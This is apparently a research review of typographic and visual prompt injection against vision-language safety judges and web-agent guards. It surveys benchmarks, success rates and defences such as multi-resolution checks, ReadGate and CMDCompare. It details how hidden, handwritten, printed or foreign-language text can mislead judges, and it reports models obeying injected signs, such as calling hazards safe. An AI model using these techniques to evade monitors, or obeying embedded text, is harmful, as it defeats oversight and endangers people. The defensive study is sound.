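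| Size after shrinking | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 224 pixels | 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR over 300 images, average of four VLMs | 58.75% | 17.68% | 6.85% | 5.60% |

The effect was strong at 64 pixels but small at the sizes that VLMs normally use. It also concerns only whether models read the hidden words, not whether they act on them. When the team put the pictures on web pages, agents noticed the hidden words much more often than in the baseline but took actions that served the attacker in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% in the baseline.

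Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people would miss the words in a full-size image. People may read the text in pictures like these better than the models do, which would make the technique useful for hiding text from a judge.

### Words that people see in a scene

In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 such images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. Each had text, such as a web address, contact details or a slogan, built into its large-scale structure, so that a person could read it directly or by squinting. Six people transcribed the images and scored 98.6 out of 100 for how closely their letters matched the reference text. The table uses the same measure to show how five VLMs scored on the original images and on two smaller versions.

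| Model | Original | Shrunk to one-eighth | Shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

The people were looking for text, and a moderator in a hurry would do worse. The researchers also chose pictures of a kind that a moderation model was already missing, so the scores don't measure how common such pictures are. The gap between people and models is still very large, and recent commercial models did no better than a small open one.

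To find the cause, Peng and colleagues ran more tests on Qwen3.5-9B. Blurring the originals without shrinking them raised its score from 26.4 to 39.3. When they limited the model to 64 image tokens, blurring raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Increasing the contrast alone didn't help. The main problem seems to be that fine texture masks the letters, although the number of tokens may matter too.

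The model's internal vectors contained some trace of the text. A simple classifier using these vectors could detect whether generated pictures contained hidden text, with a score of at least 0.956, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores for identifying individual characters were lower, at best 0.718 for Chinese and 0.612 for Latin letters.

Shrinking probably helps mainly by removing this texture. It also cuts the number of image tokens, from a median of 400 to 64 for Qwen3.5-9B, although the software enlarges both small versions to about 256 pixels on each side before the model processes them. But shrinking didn't help GPT-6 Astra, and the smallest version halved Claude's score, so an operator can't assume that a fix for one judge will work for another.

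Results on a smaller benchmark of hidden text and objects conflict. *SemVink* (2025) reports that VLMs recognised at most 5.36% of the items at full size and 91% to 100% after the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. On the benchmark's 56 text images, Peng and colleagues found that no off-the-shelf model exceeded 34% after shrinking. Their two human readers recovered the hidden text in 35.7% of these images on average, so people can't read much of the benchmark's text either. On generated images with clearer characters, *SMSP* (2026) found that people were nearly perfect, while the accuracy of six leading models dropped by more than 65%.

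A judge must decide whether an image is harmful as well as read it. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models directly whether pictures were hateful. They generated 1,571 scenes with a slur or a hate symbol built into them, and annotators who knew the list of possible messages saw 1,031 of these immediately. GPT-4o flagged every slur and symbol shown plainly, but only 2.3% of the scenes with slurs and 3.2% of those with symbols. The best of nine VLMs reached 10.2%, and the best of six moderation classifiers reached 24.5%.

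Blurring the pictures and then evening out their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%. Every picture in the test was hateful, so the test can't show whether these changes helped the model recognize hateful content or just made it flag all pictures of this kind.

In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) added harmless pictures with hidden digits to their tests and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Guessing gives 50%, and no fixed filter got much above 60%. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit of filtering disappears when false alarms are counted.

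### Harmful words drawn with harmless characters

Text can also hide a word in ASCII art, where small typed characters form a larger picture or word. Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, drew 20 harmful English words and 20 harmful Chinese words this way. They filled the strokes with one of eight kinds of character, made each image at ten sizes starting at a tenth of full scale, and tested eight VLMs. They counted a word as detected if the model labelled the image's dominant emotion "Negative".

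Across all models, sizes and both languages, the detection rate was 45.3% for words drawn with solid blocks, 41.2% with cheerful emoji, 20.6% with positive Chinese words and 6.2% with positive English words. The rate for each of the other fills (symbols, digits, capital letters and lines of poetry) was between 13% and 28%. At full size, the two best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, detected none of the English words drawn with capital letters, positive English words or poetry.

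Detection usually improved as the images got smaller. The improvement was significant in 37 of the 62 testable combinations of model and fill, and detection never got significantly worse. The likely reason is that a full-size image contains two readable messages, the large word and the small characters that fill it, and the models attend to the small ones. Shrinking the image blurs the characters together until only the large word is readable. When the fill was solid blocks, which contain no competing message, only one of the eight models showed a significant trend.

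The emotion label is a questionable measure of detection because Hua and West never asked the models whether the image was harmful or what it said. In one sample answer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly read a disguised spelling of a mild swear word, described it as plain text with no emotional content and answered "Neutral". Hua and West counted this as a miss. A word drawn in solid blocks is essentially large print, so the 45.3% detection rate for such words probably has more to do with the label and with weak models than with hidden text. They also drew no harmless words for comparison, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

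The differences between fills are more trustworthy because the harmful words were the same each time. Readable characters seem to interfere with detection whatever they mean. Digits and capital letters have no positive meaning, yet they also reduced detection sharply, and the models detected images filled with positive emoji nearly as often as those filled with blocks. These results make it less likely that positive words reduced detection only by making the overall emotion less negative, which could happen even with a model that reads both messages. Repeating the experiment with a direct question about harm would show how many of the misses matter for moderation.

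Hua and West tested 20 words per language, so each of their comparisons between English and Chinese could detect only a large difference. They found a significant difference in only 30 of 640 comparisons (4.7%) and conclude that the two languages gave similar results, but smaller differences may well exist. For example, if a model caught 1 of the 20 English words and 6 of the 20 Chinese words, Fisher's exact test, which they used for small counts, would give a p-value of about 0.09. That is not significant even before their correction for multiple tests.

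The language of the fill had a clearer effect. When positive Chinese words filled the strokes, the two Chinese-built models (Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL) detected 69% of the harmful words at the smallest size, compared with 36% for the other six models. At 80% of full scale and above, the two Chinese-built models detected none, while the other six detected 11% to 13%. The gap was much smaller with English fill. Models that read Chinese well may be more easily distracted by legible Chinese characters, but two models are too few to establish that.

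A judge can also miss harmful content because something in the image makes it refuse to answer. Lee and colleagues count invalid outputs as unsuccessful attacks, so their success rates would leave out this failure.

### Choosing a resolution

The advice on resizing conflicts because it responds to different attacks. Hua and West recommend that moderation systems shrink images until the large shapes stand out, so that the judge can read words that people already see. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking images at all, because shrinking can reveal words to the model that people can't see in the original. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead and showing users exactly what the model will receive.

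Any single resolution leaves an operator exposed. At full size, the judge can read small lettering meant to steer it but may miss a slur spread across the whole picture. At a small size, it can't read captions and contact details that it needs, and an attacker who knows the resizing method can embed text that appears only after resizing. Lee and colleagues also found that shrinking images doesn't stop ordinary overlays. The best size depends on the model too, as the scores for Claude and Qwen on the moderation images show.

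Training can make it less risky to show a judge each image at only one resolution. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to read hidden text in the original images, using shrunken copies only during training. Its score rose from 26.5 to 88.6, while its performance on general reading and document tests fell slightly. This training helps the judge read text that people see and it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't stop the judge from relying on faint text that people overlook.

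Judges can instead check several versions of each image. Chen and Soydaner's detector, which matches pictures against a library of known hateful messages, reached 79.5% balanced accuracy when they trained it on the original view alone and 93.2% with seven views. Zhao and colleagues likewise had more success with a filter that compares text across sizes than with any single transformation.

The operator then has to combine the verdicts. If one "unsafe" verdict is enough to block an image, the judge may catch a hidden slur that is legible in only one version, and a reassuring caption has to mislead the judge in every version. This rule also causes more false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images in each of ten versions, and these errors were independent, it would block 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, of harmless images. Errors on versions of the same picture will tend to coincide,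 so the real figure should be lower. The rule also helps anyone who wants a harmless image blocked, because alarming text would have to appear at only one size.

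## Do handwriting and languages other than English change the result?

In most experiments, researchers type English words onto a digital image. Attackers can also photograph a handwritten note, put up a printed sign, or use a language that people nearby can't read. When models are asked to name objects, handwriting misleads them about as often as typed text does, and signs in other languages have worked in a few demonstrations. No published study seems to have tested either against a judge of harmful content.

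### Handwritten notes

In *SCAM* (2025; journal version 2026), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues built the largest collection of real typographic attacks to date. Nine people wrote English words on sticky notes, put each note beside an unrelated object and photographed the pair with their phones. The 1,162 photographs show 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases, some of them traffic terms. The largest earlier collection has 1,000 images but only 100 objects and 100 words.

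The team made two edited copies of every photograph. NoSCAM covers the writing with the colour of the note. SynthSCAM puts the same word back in a typed font, in the colour of the original ink. A SCAM photograph and its NoSCAM copy have the same object, lighting and note, so any loss of accuracy must come from the writing and not from the note hiding part of the scene. Comparing SCAM with SynthSCAM shows whether the look of the writing matters, but it doesn't isolate handwriting, because digital letters on a flat patch of colour also lack the shadows and creases of a real note. No copy has a nonsense word, so the collection can't show how much of the effect depends on meaning.

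Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 models that match images with captions, such as CLIP, and 12 generative VLMs, which write an answer. Each model had to choose between the name of an object and the word on a note in the image. Handwriting lowered the caption-matching models' average accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and typed text lowered it by 36. The generative VLMs averaged 98.6% when the note was blank, 72.0% with handwriting and 74.4% with typed text. The table gives the accuracy of eight of these VLMs in per cent.

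| Model | Note without writing | Handwriting | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 94.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 90.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23 | 88.12 | 87.18 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 85.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 | 83.65 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 | 61.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.24 | 58.05 | 64.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 | 64.80 |

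Handwriting misled eight of the 12 generative models more than typed text did, although the difference was usually small. GPT-4o chose the written word for about 37 of the 1,162 handwritten notes, compared with six errors when there was no writing. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic text is a reliable substitute for handwriting. This holds for average accuracy but less well for individual photographs. The table shows how many photographs each kind of text caused a model to get wrong, averaged over the 12 generative models.

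| | Typed text worked | Typed text failed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting worked | 201 | 124 |
| Handwriting failed | 96 | 741 |

Typed and handwritten text had the same result on 81% of the photographs, compared with about 61% if the results were unrelated. But typed text failed on 124 of the 325 photographs where handwriting worked, or 38%. For the caption-matching models, it failed on only 18 of 359, or 5%. A developer who tests a generative model with typed overlays alone would therefore get roughly the right success rate but miss many of the images where handwriting would work.

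A larger language model generally helped, as the results for LLaVA and Gemma suggest, but the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 reached only 71% on handwriting. Training LLaVA with a different image network didn't make it more accurate on SCAM, even though handwriting lowered that network's accuracy by only 25 points when the team tested it alone, compared with 65 for the usual one.

These experiments differ from safety judging because the written word was always one of only two possible answers, so it was directly relevant to the question. Rohin Shah's objection to the apple and iPod test also applies here, since no answer described an object with a note beside it. A judge asked whether a picture is violent would have no reason to answer "taxi", and nobody has measured how it responds to a handwritten claim that the scene is staged.

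### Printed signs

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied signs that people might encounter while wearing smart glasses. Every physical sign was printed, so the results aren't evidence about handwriting. Most signs had commands on them about what the model should answer or how it should describe the scene, whereas SCAM uses single words that aren't commands.

The team tested 12 VLMs on six tasks. The digital test used 100 images per task, with the text added by computer. For the physical test, the team placed printed signs in indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses. GPT-5.2 classified each answer by whether it served the attacker. The team calculated the attack success rate (ASR) over all test cases, including any that the model would have got wrong without the sign.

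The table shows the physical results for photographs taken in bright light from within two metres. The first column of figures gives the average across all 12 models.

| Attacker's aim | All 12 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a hazard safe | 49% | 62% | 62% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Give the wrong exit direction | 37% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 54% | 100% |
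| Refuse to analyse the scene | 34% | 31% | 35% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Describe a person negatively | 25% | 0% | 54% | 77% | 92% | 69% |
| Describe an event negatively | 12% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 31% | 8% |
| Use an offensive word | 7% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 35% | 27% |

The attack worked best when a model had to judge whether the way ahead was safe. This is the task closest to a safety judge's work, and Li and colleagues suggest that injected text influences decisions more easily than it influences descriptions. An attacker also needs just one wrong judgement to get a staircase called safe, whereas getting a model to use an offensive word means overcoming its training.

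Qwen and Gemini models were generally more vulnerable than Claude and GPT models in both the digital and the physical tests. But models from the same family can differ widely on a single task. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified hazards as safe in 88% of cases, compared with 0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each task used about 26 photographs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

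Larger models were more vulnerable here, the opposite of the general pattern in SCAM. Averaged over the six tasks, the ASR was 11% for GPT-4o mini and 28% for GPT-4o, 7% and 38% for the smaller and larger Qwen2.5-VL, and 35% and 67% for the smaller and larger Qwen3-VL. The most likely reason is that the signs contain instructions, which stronger language models are better at following, whereas SCAM's notes contain a wrong answer, which stronger models can recognise as irrelevant. This is only a guess, because the experiments also use different images and questions.

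The signs' average ASR across the 12 models fell from 27% at one metre to 13% at two and a half metres. Dim light lowered it only from 22% to 20%, and photographing the sign at an angle lowered it from 22% to 19%. The highest digital ASR was 96%, but the digital and physical tests used different pictures rather than matched copies like SCAM's, so the study can't show how much of its strength an attack keeps when printed.

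*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) also used printed signs. The researchers put an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle and asked a VLM whether the vehicle should proceed. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4% of the photographs without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL, an open model, were 17%, 54% and 42%. These figures are close to a best case for the attacker, because the team had searched for effective wording and colours. In one answer, GPT-4o identified a possible collision but still chose to proceed, because it took the sign as an indication that moving was safe.

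### What a foreign-language attack needs

Because an English sign on an English-speaking street is easy to spot, Burbano and colleagues showed a driving model signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English. Each sign made the model turn left in a scene where pedestrians were crossing. For the Chinese and Spanish signs, the model's explanation attributed the turn to the traffic signal, so a reader might not suspect the sign. These were single examples, with no success rate for any language. Li and colleagues also made Chinese and German versions of their signs and report that these can mislead models, but give no separate figures for them.

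To steer a judge in another language, the text has to pass three steps. The judge must read the script, understand the sentence, and treat it as relevant to the verdict. If r is the chance that it reads the words correctly, u the chance that it understands words it has read, and w the chance that words it has understood change the verdict, then the attack succeeds with probability

P = r · u · w

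As an invented example, suppose a judge can read the embedded text in 95% of cases, understands it in 90% of those, and is swayed by it in half of the cases where it understands. The attack then works about 43% of the time. If the judge can read the script in only one case in five, the figure falls to 9%. This calculation leaves out verdicts that change merely because the text is distracting. A failed attack is hard to interpret, because a judge that ignores a Korean caption may have sensibly dismissed it or never have understood it. Asking the judge to copy the words, translate them and then give its verdict would separate failures of reading, failures of understanding and deliberate dismissals.

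For most of the world's scripts, the main obstacle to the attack is that models can't reliably read the text. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested models on clean and degraded images of text in more than 100 scripts. Most models did well on fewer than ten, and even the strongest failed to generalise beyond thirty. On unfamiliar scripts, they produced noise or characters from a similar, more familiar script. Models generally did better on scripts they had probably seen more of in training.

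A model that handles a language well in one script may do worse in another. Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Not Truly Multilingual*, gave ten VLMs the same visual tasks in the three scripts used for Punjabi: Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi (a right-to-left script related to Arabic) and Roman letters. Accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points between scripts. In a companion paper, *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026), Llama-3.2-11B scored about 62% in Gurmukhi and 46% in Shahmukhi, and GPT-4o scored 91% and 87%. Nine of the ten models scored lowest in Shahmukhi.

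Writing direction doesn't necessarily explain the gap between scripts, because models have probably also seen much less Shahmukhi in training. The gap appeared even when the models answered without the picture, so part of the difficulty must lie in understanding the text. A judge could therefore transcribe a right-to-left caption perfectly and still handle it poorly.

### Translated overlays and typing errors

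The authenticity study comes closest to testing foreign-language text against a judge. Lee and colleagues translated their English overlays into Korean, Chinese and Spanish, and tried them on Ivy and Veritas++ with the 200 images from their opacity test. Translation removed most of the effect of labels and instructions meant to make photographs look fake, but instructions and file paths meant to make fakes look real kept much of their effect.

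This difference may have less to do with language than it seems. In the English tests, even random words made these two detectors call some fakes real, but hardly ever made them call photographs fake. A Korean overlay could therefore make some fakes look real without the detector understanding any of it. Making a photograph look fake requires the detector to connect the words with the verdict "fake", and translation weakened this attack the most. Testing random words in Korean, Chinese and Spanish would show how much of the remaining effect comes from meaning.

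The results are averages over two specialised detectors. The test did not include GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5, and a large commercial model may well understand all three languages, so it would be risky to assume that translation protects such a model.

Lee and colleagues also introduced typing errors by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The instruction became less effective as the error rate rose, while the file path's effect stayed fairly stable. They suggest that a path remains recognisable by its structure even when some letters are wrong.

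The errors were also milder for file paths. The error rate applied to each letter in short instructions but to each word in paths, where every selected word got one wrong letter. At a 30% rate, a four-letter word such as "real" would stay intact 24% of the time (0.7^4) in an instruction and 70% of the time in a path. Paths might lose as much of their effect as instructions if both had the same share of wrong letters.

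### Judges trained mainly in English

Research on harmful text in other languages mostly tests assistants rather than judges. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 harmful image-question pairs in ten languages, including right-to-left Arabic. Where the harm was mainly in the image, open VLMs gave harmful answers to 34.4% of the requests in English and Chinese and 31.7% of those in the other eight languages. A third of these images contained no text, so the figures only partly reflect how the models respond to text they read in images.

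The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that judges are safer in the other languages. The team attributes it to models understanding images less well in those languages, and in one example an Arabic request produced a harmless answer because the model had misinterpreted the image. An assistant that misreads a harmful request may fail to help with it, but a judge that misreads it may pass it as safe. Poor reading makes a judge harder to steer with embedded text but more prone to miss harmful text, and missing it is the more likely problem in the many scripts that models can barely read.

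Better reading of other languages may also expose weaker safety training in them. Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three Qwen generations in the main comparison, reversed the pattern, giving harmful answers 26.4% of the time in English and Chinese and 29.8% in the other languages. When the harm was in the typed question instead, the newer models were safer in every language but improved more in English and Chinese. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL, the share of harmful answers fell from 67.8% to 23.8% in those two languages and from 70.3% to 35.7% in the others, so the gap grew from 2.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

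*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) also places translated harmful text in images, but the judge in that study assesses the assistant's reply. Judging replies seems to work reasonably well across languages. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts on assistants' answers with human verdicts and found 95.8% agreement in English, 92.7% in Arabic and 91.4% in Finnish. The answers were typed text, and nobody was trying to mislead the judge.

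Guard models have a similar gap in their testing. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA guard model that judges images and text in 12 languages. On harmful prompts from the PolyGuard benchmark, its F1 score was 0.846 in English, 0.801 in Arabic and 0.781 in Thai. F1 combines missed harm and false alarms, and a perfect judge scores 1. The differences are moderate, and the model's training covered much more than English, although its image data started as English examples that were then translated.

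The multilingual benchmarks contain typed text, and NVIDIA tested images separately, so the scores don't show whether the guard would catch a threat written in Thai on an image, or whether a Thai caption calling the image harmless would change the guard's verdict.

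## Can a judge tell a diverting command from ordinary text on a screen?

A checkout page may legitimately tell the reader to sign in, accept cookies, choose a delivery date and confirm an address. A judge that flagged every command would stop a web agent on almost every page. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *AlignSentinel* for models that read only typed text. Existing detectors typically treat any instruction in outside content as malicious, so they can flag a grammar tool for advising an agent to simplify its sentences. Jia and colleagues instead sort inputs into those whose instruction conflicts with the task, those whose instruction supports it, and those with no instruction.

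A judge of screenshots has to tell a diverting command from ordinary text using pixels, by comparing each command with what the user asked for. Lee and Choi published Mind2Web-Injection, a benchmark for this task, in September 2026.

### One page, two commands

The benchmark starts from 2,092 full-page screenshots of real shopping, travel and entertainment sites. For each page, a language model wrote up to five harmless user requests based on the page's text. Another model wrote three pieces of text for each request: one that diverts the agent from it, one that supports it and one that is neutral. It wrote all three at once so that their style would match. A VLM chose a place for one of them, and software drew it onto the screenshot, so the researchers know exactly which pixels contain it.

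This produced 9,954 pairs, each with a request and a screenshot. The inserted text is diverting in 62% of them, supporting in 24% and neutral in 14%. The judge should answer "divergent" when the text is diverting and "aligned" when it is supporting or neutral.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for the nightly rate of a hotel's deluxe room. The diverting text is a banner with a command to visit the gift-card page first. The supporting text is a command to open the room-rates tab, and the neutral text gives the breakfast hours. Suppose the room-rates command replaces the gift-card command in the screenshot, while the banner keeps its position, colours and style. The correct verdict changes from "divergent" to "aligned", although the page still has a banner with a command on it. A judge that reacts to the look of the banner will give both versions the same verdict and get one wrong.

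Lee and Choi made 6,168 of these twins, one for nearly every diverting screenshot. They tested six general VLMs with the same prompt. It lists warning signs, such as urgency and false claims of authority, and states that ordinary interface commands are not divergent in themselves. When a judge answers "divergent", it must quote the text responsible and draw a box around it.

### Finding the attack and pointing to it

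Average precision (AP) measures how well a judge's 0-to-100 scores for divergence rank diverting screenshots above the rest. With the screenshots sorted from highest score to lowest, the precision at each diverting screenshot is the share of screenshots up to and including it that are diverting. AP is the average of these precisions. For example, if the first, second and fourth of four screenshots are diverting, the AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92. Random scores would get about 0.62 on this benchmark, because 62% of the screenshots are diverting.

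AP takes no account of the box. To score that, Lee and Choi divide the area that the judge's box shares with the true one by the total area the two boxes cover. If the gift-card banner measures 600 by 50 pixels and the judge draws a box of 600 by 120 pixels around it, the overlap is 30,000 / 72,000, or 0.42. The main results count an overlap of 0.3 or more as correct. Localisation accuracy is the share of detected attacks that the judge locates correctly, and recall is the share of all attacks that it detects. Evidence-aligned detection (EAD) is the share of all attacks that it both detects and locates:

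EAD = recall × localisation accuracy

Recall therefore follows from the other two. For GPT-5.6-luna it is 0.640 / 0.886, or about 72%, and for Qwen3-VL-32B it is 0.453 / 0.940, or about 48%. Qwen3-VL-32B locates the attacks it detects better than any other model in the test, but it fails to detect about half of all attacks.

| Judge | AP | Recall | Localisation accuracy | EAD | Quoted the right text | False alarms |
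|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 72% | 0.886 | 0.640 | 90.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 48% | 0.940 | 0.453 | 98.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 54% | 0.788 | 0.426 | 98.1% | 17.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.751 | 40% | 0.117 | 0.047 | 91.3% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.726 | 63% | 0.028 | 0.018 | 42.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.709 | 42% | 0.476 | 0.201 | 82.2% | 17.6% |

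Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout have almost the same AP, but Qwen's EAD is nine times Llama's. Most of that gap comes from how accurately the models place their boxes. Qwen's localisation accuracy is about 6.7 times Llama's and its recall about 1.35 times, which together multiply to nine.

Lee and Choi present this as a case of correct verdicts with the wrong evidence. That description only partly fits Llama-4-Scout, which quoted the right text for 91.3% of the attacks it detected. It had apparently read the command but could not give its coordinates. A low EAD means that the highlighted box will mislead a human reviewer, but it doesn't show that the verdict was a lucky guess. Gemma-3-27B is more worrying, because it usually quoted the wrong text and also flagged nearly half of the harmless screenshots.

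### Does the verdict depend on the command?

A judge can find the right banner and still flag it only because it looks like an attack. Lee and Choi ran two tests for this, using only attacks the judge had already detected. Each test changes one side of the comparison so that "aligned" becomes the correct answer.

The first test changes the user's request to match the command the judge quoted earlier. In the hotel example, the user would now ask the agent to visit the gift-card page. The judge receives only the new request and its earlier quotation, without the screenshot, so the test isolates the comparison between two pieces of typed text, which should be easy for a strong model when they match. GPT-5.6-luna changed its verdict to "aligned" in 99.9% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 58.7%. In the other 41%, Qwen still called the command a diversion even though the user had asked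 for it.

The second test keeps the request but replaces the screenshot with its twin, so the judge must also find and read the new text. GPT-5.6-luna's result fell to 79.8%. It was almost the same (79.7%) when Lee and Choi counted only the attacks it had located correctly, so locating the attack did not make the verdict more responsive.

Both tests leave out missed attacks, so a judge that detects few attacks can still score well. Multiplying recall by the second test's result gives a stricter measure, the share of all twin pairs in which the judge got both versions right.

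| Judge | "Aligned" after the request changed | "Aligned" after the screenshot changed | Both versions right, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 99.9% | 79.8% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.7% | 69.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.2% | 60.8% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.9% | 65.5% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.8% | 46.3% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.9% | 22.9% | 15% |

Random guessing would get both versions in a pair right 25% of the time. The two Gemma models did worse because they often gave both versions the same verdict. Even the best judge failed on about 40% of pairs.

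Some of these failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. Models wrote the texts and their labels, with limited human checking, and a supporting command is rarely identical to the request. Opening the room-rates tab is a sensible way to find a price, but a strict judge could classify it as an unrequested step.

### What ReadGate and CMDCompare repair

Lee and Choi used two additional procedures, without retraining, to find out where the judges go wrong. One, ReadGate, repairs the judge's box. It draws the box on the screenshot and asks the same model to transcribe the text inside, without showing it the earlier quotation. If the transcription is close enough to the quotation, ReadGate keeps the box. Otherwise, the model picks the numbered strips of the page that contain the quoted text, and OCR narrows them to a new box. An earlier version asked the model whether the quoted text was in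 the box, and the model approved many wrong boxes.

At a stricter overlap threshold of 0.5, ReadGate raised Llama-4-Scout's localisation accuracy from 3.8% to 32.7% and Gemma-4-31B's from 25.3% to 49.0%. GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 71.7%, but rebuilding all its boxes would have lowered it to 49.1%. The large gain for Llama is further evidence that it had read the right words. ReadGate never changes a verdict, so it helps people review alarms but does not reduce missed attacks.

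CMDCompare fixes the comparison in three steps. First, the judge scans the screenshot without being shown the request and quotes any text that might be an injected command. The second step, which doesn't use the image, reduces each quotation to one short command. The third checks whether carrying out that command instead would deviate from the request.

In the first test, where the request changes, this raised Llama-4-Scout's result from 29.9% to 91.2% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 58.7% to 73.1%. Gemma-3-27B's result fell from 52.9% to 27.0%, probably because a careful comparison doesn't help when the quotation is wrong. The table shows the results for the twins.

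| Judge | Recall, before and after | Twins wrongly flagged, before and after | Both versions right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 73% → 70% | 17% → 18% | 59% → 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% → 70% | 20% → 33% | 33% → 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% → 74% | 28% → 35% | 33% → 42% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 40% → 61% | 19% → 24% | 26% → 39% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42% → 40% | 31% → 11% | 19% → 32% |
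| Gemma-3-27B | 63% → 76% | 60% → 64% | 15% → 19% |

Lee and Choi conclude that the benefit does not generally carry over to the twins, since the share of detected attacks with a correct twin clearly rose only for Gemma-4-31B. But with CMDCompare, four of the models also detected many attacks they had missed before, so that share no longer covers the same pairs. Over all pairs, five of the six models got both versions right more often. CMDCompare therefore looks more useful for weaker judges than Lee and Choi suggest, although most of them also flag more harmless text with it. The comparison does not account for all of the improvement, since about a third of Gemma-4-31B's correct verdicts on twins arose because the first scan quoted nothing.

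### False alarms on ordinary pages

Attacks are far rarer on the web than in a benchmark. If one screenshot in 1,000 contained an attack, a judge with GPT-5.6-luna's rates would raise about 110 false alarms per 1,000 screenshots and miss the attack more than a quarter of the time. The false-alarm figure is probably too high, because every harmless screenshot in Mind2Web-Injection also has inserted text, and only 19% of GPT-5.6-luna's false alarms were about the page's original content. On unaltered pages the false-alarm rate might be nearer 2%, which would still mean about 20 false alarms for each attack.

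Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *BrowseSafe++* by collecting 38,675 pairs of web pages, each an attacked page and a harmless copy that differ only in the injection. Most of the injections had appeared on live websites. The table gives the results for judges that received only a screenshot. Because half of the pages are harmless, recall can be calculated from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rate.

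| Judge | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained for the task | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23% | 12.5% |

The four general models are small. The study tested stronger models only on text versions of the pages, where GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5%.

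Some guards never receive the user's request. The detector in Du, Fang and colleagues' *SnapGuard* (2026) checks whether a screenshot is unusually smooth and whether its text contains typical action phrases. It detected 66% of attacks on average and flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. Without the request, it could not reliably tell the two hotel banners apart. When *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested it on deceptive pop-ups, its alarms were correct, but nearly all came from the smoothness check, often because the screenshots had plain borders that were unrelated to the attack.

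A low false-alarm rate on one set of pages may not hold on another. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard that receives the request, the screenshot and the page's HTML code. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger version of that guard, which flagged about 1% of the harmless pages in *WARD*'s own test set but 13.1% of the steps on WebArena, a collection of ordinary web tasks. Those tasks took nine or ten steps on average, so about three-quarters of them would set off at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The larger of *WARD*'s own guards flagged 0.25% of the WebArena steps.

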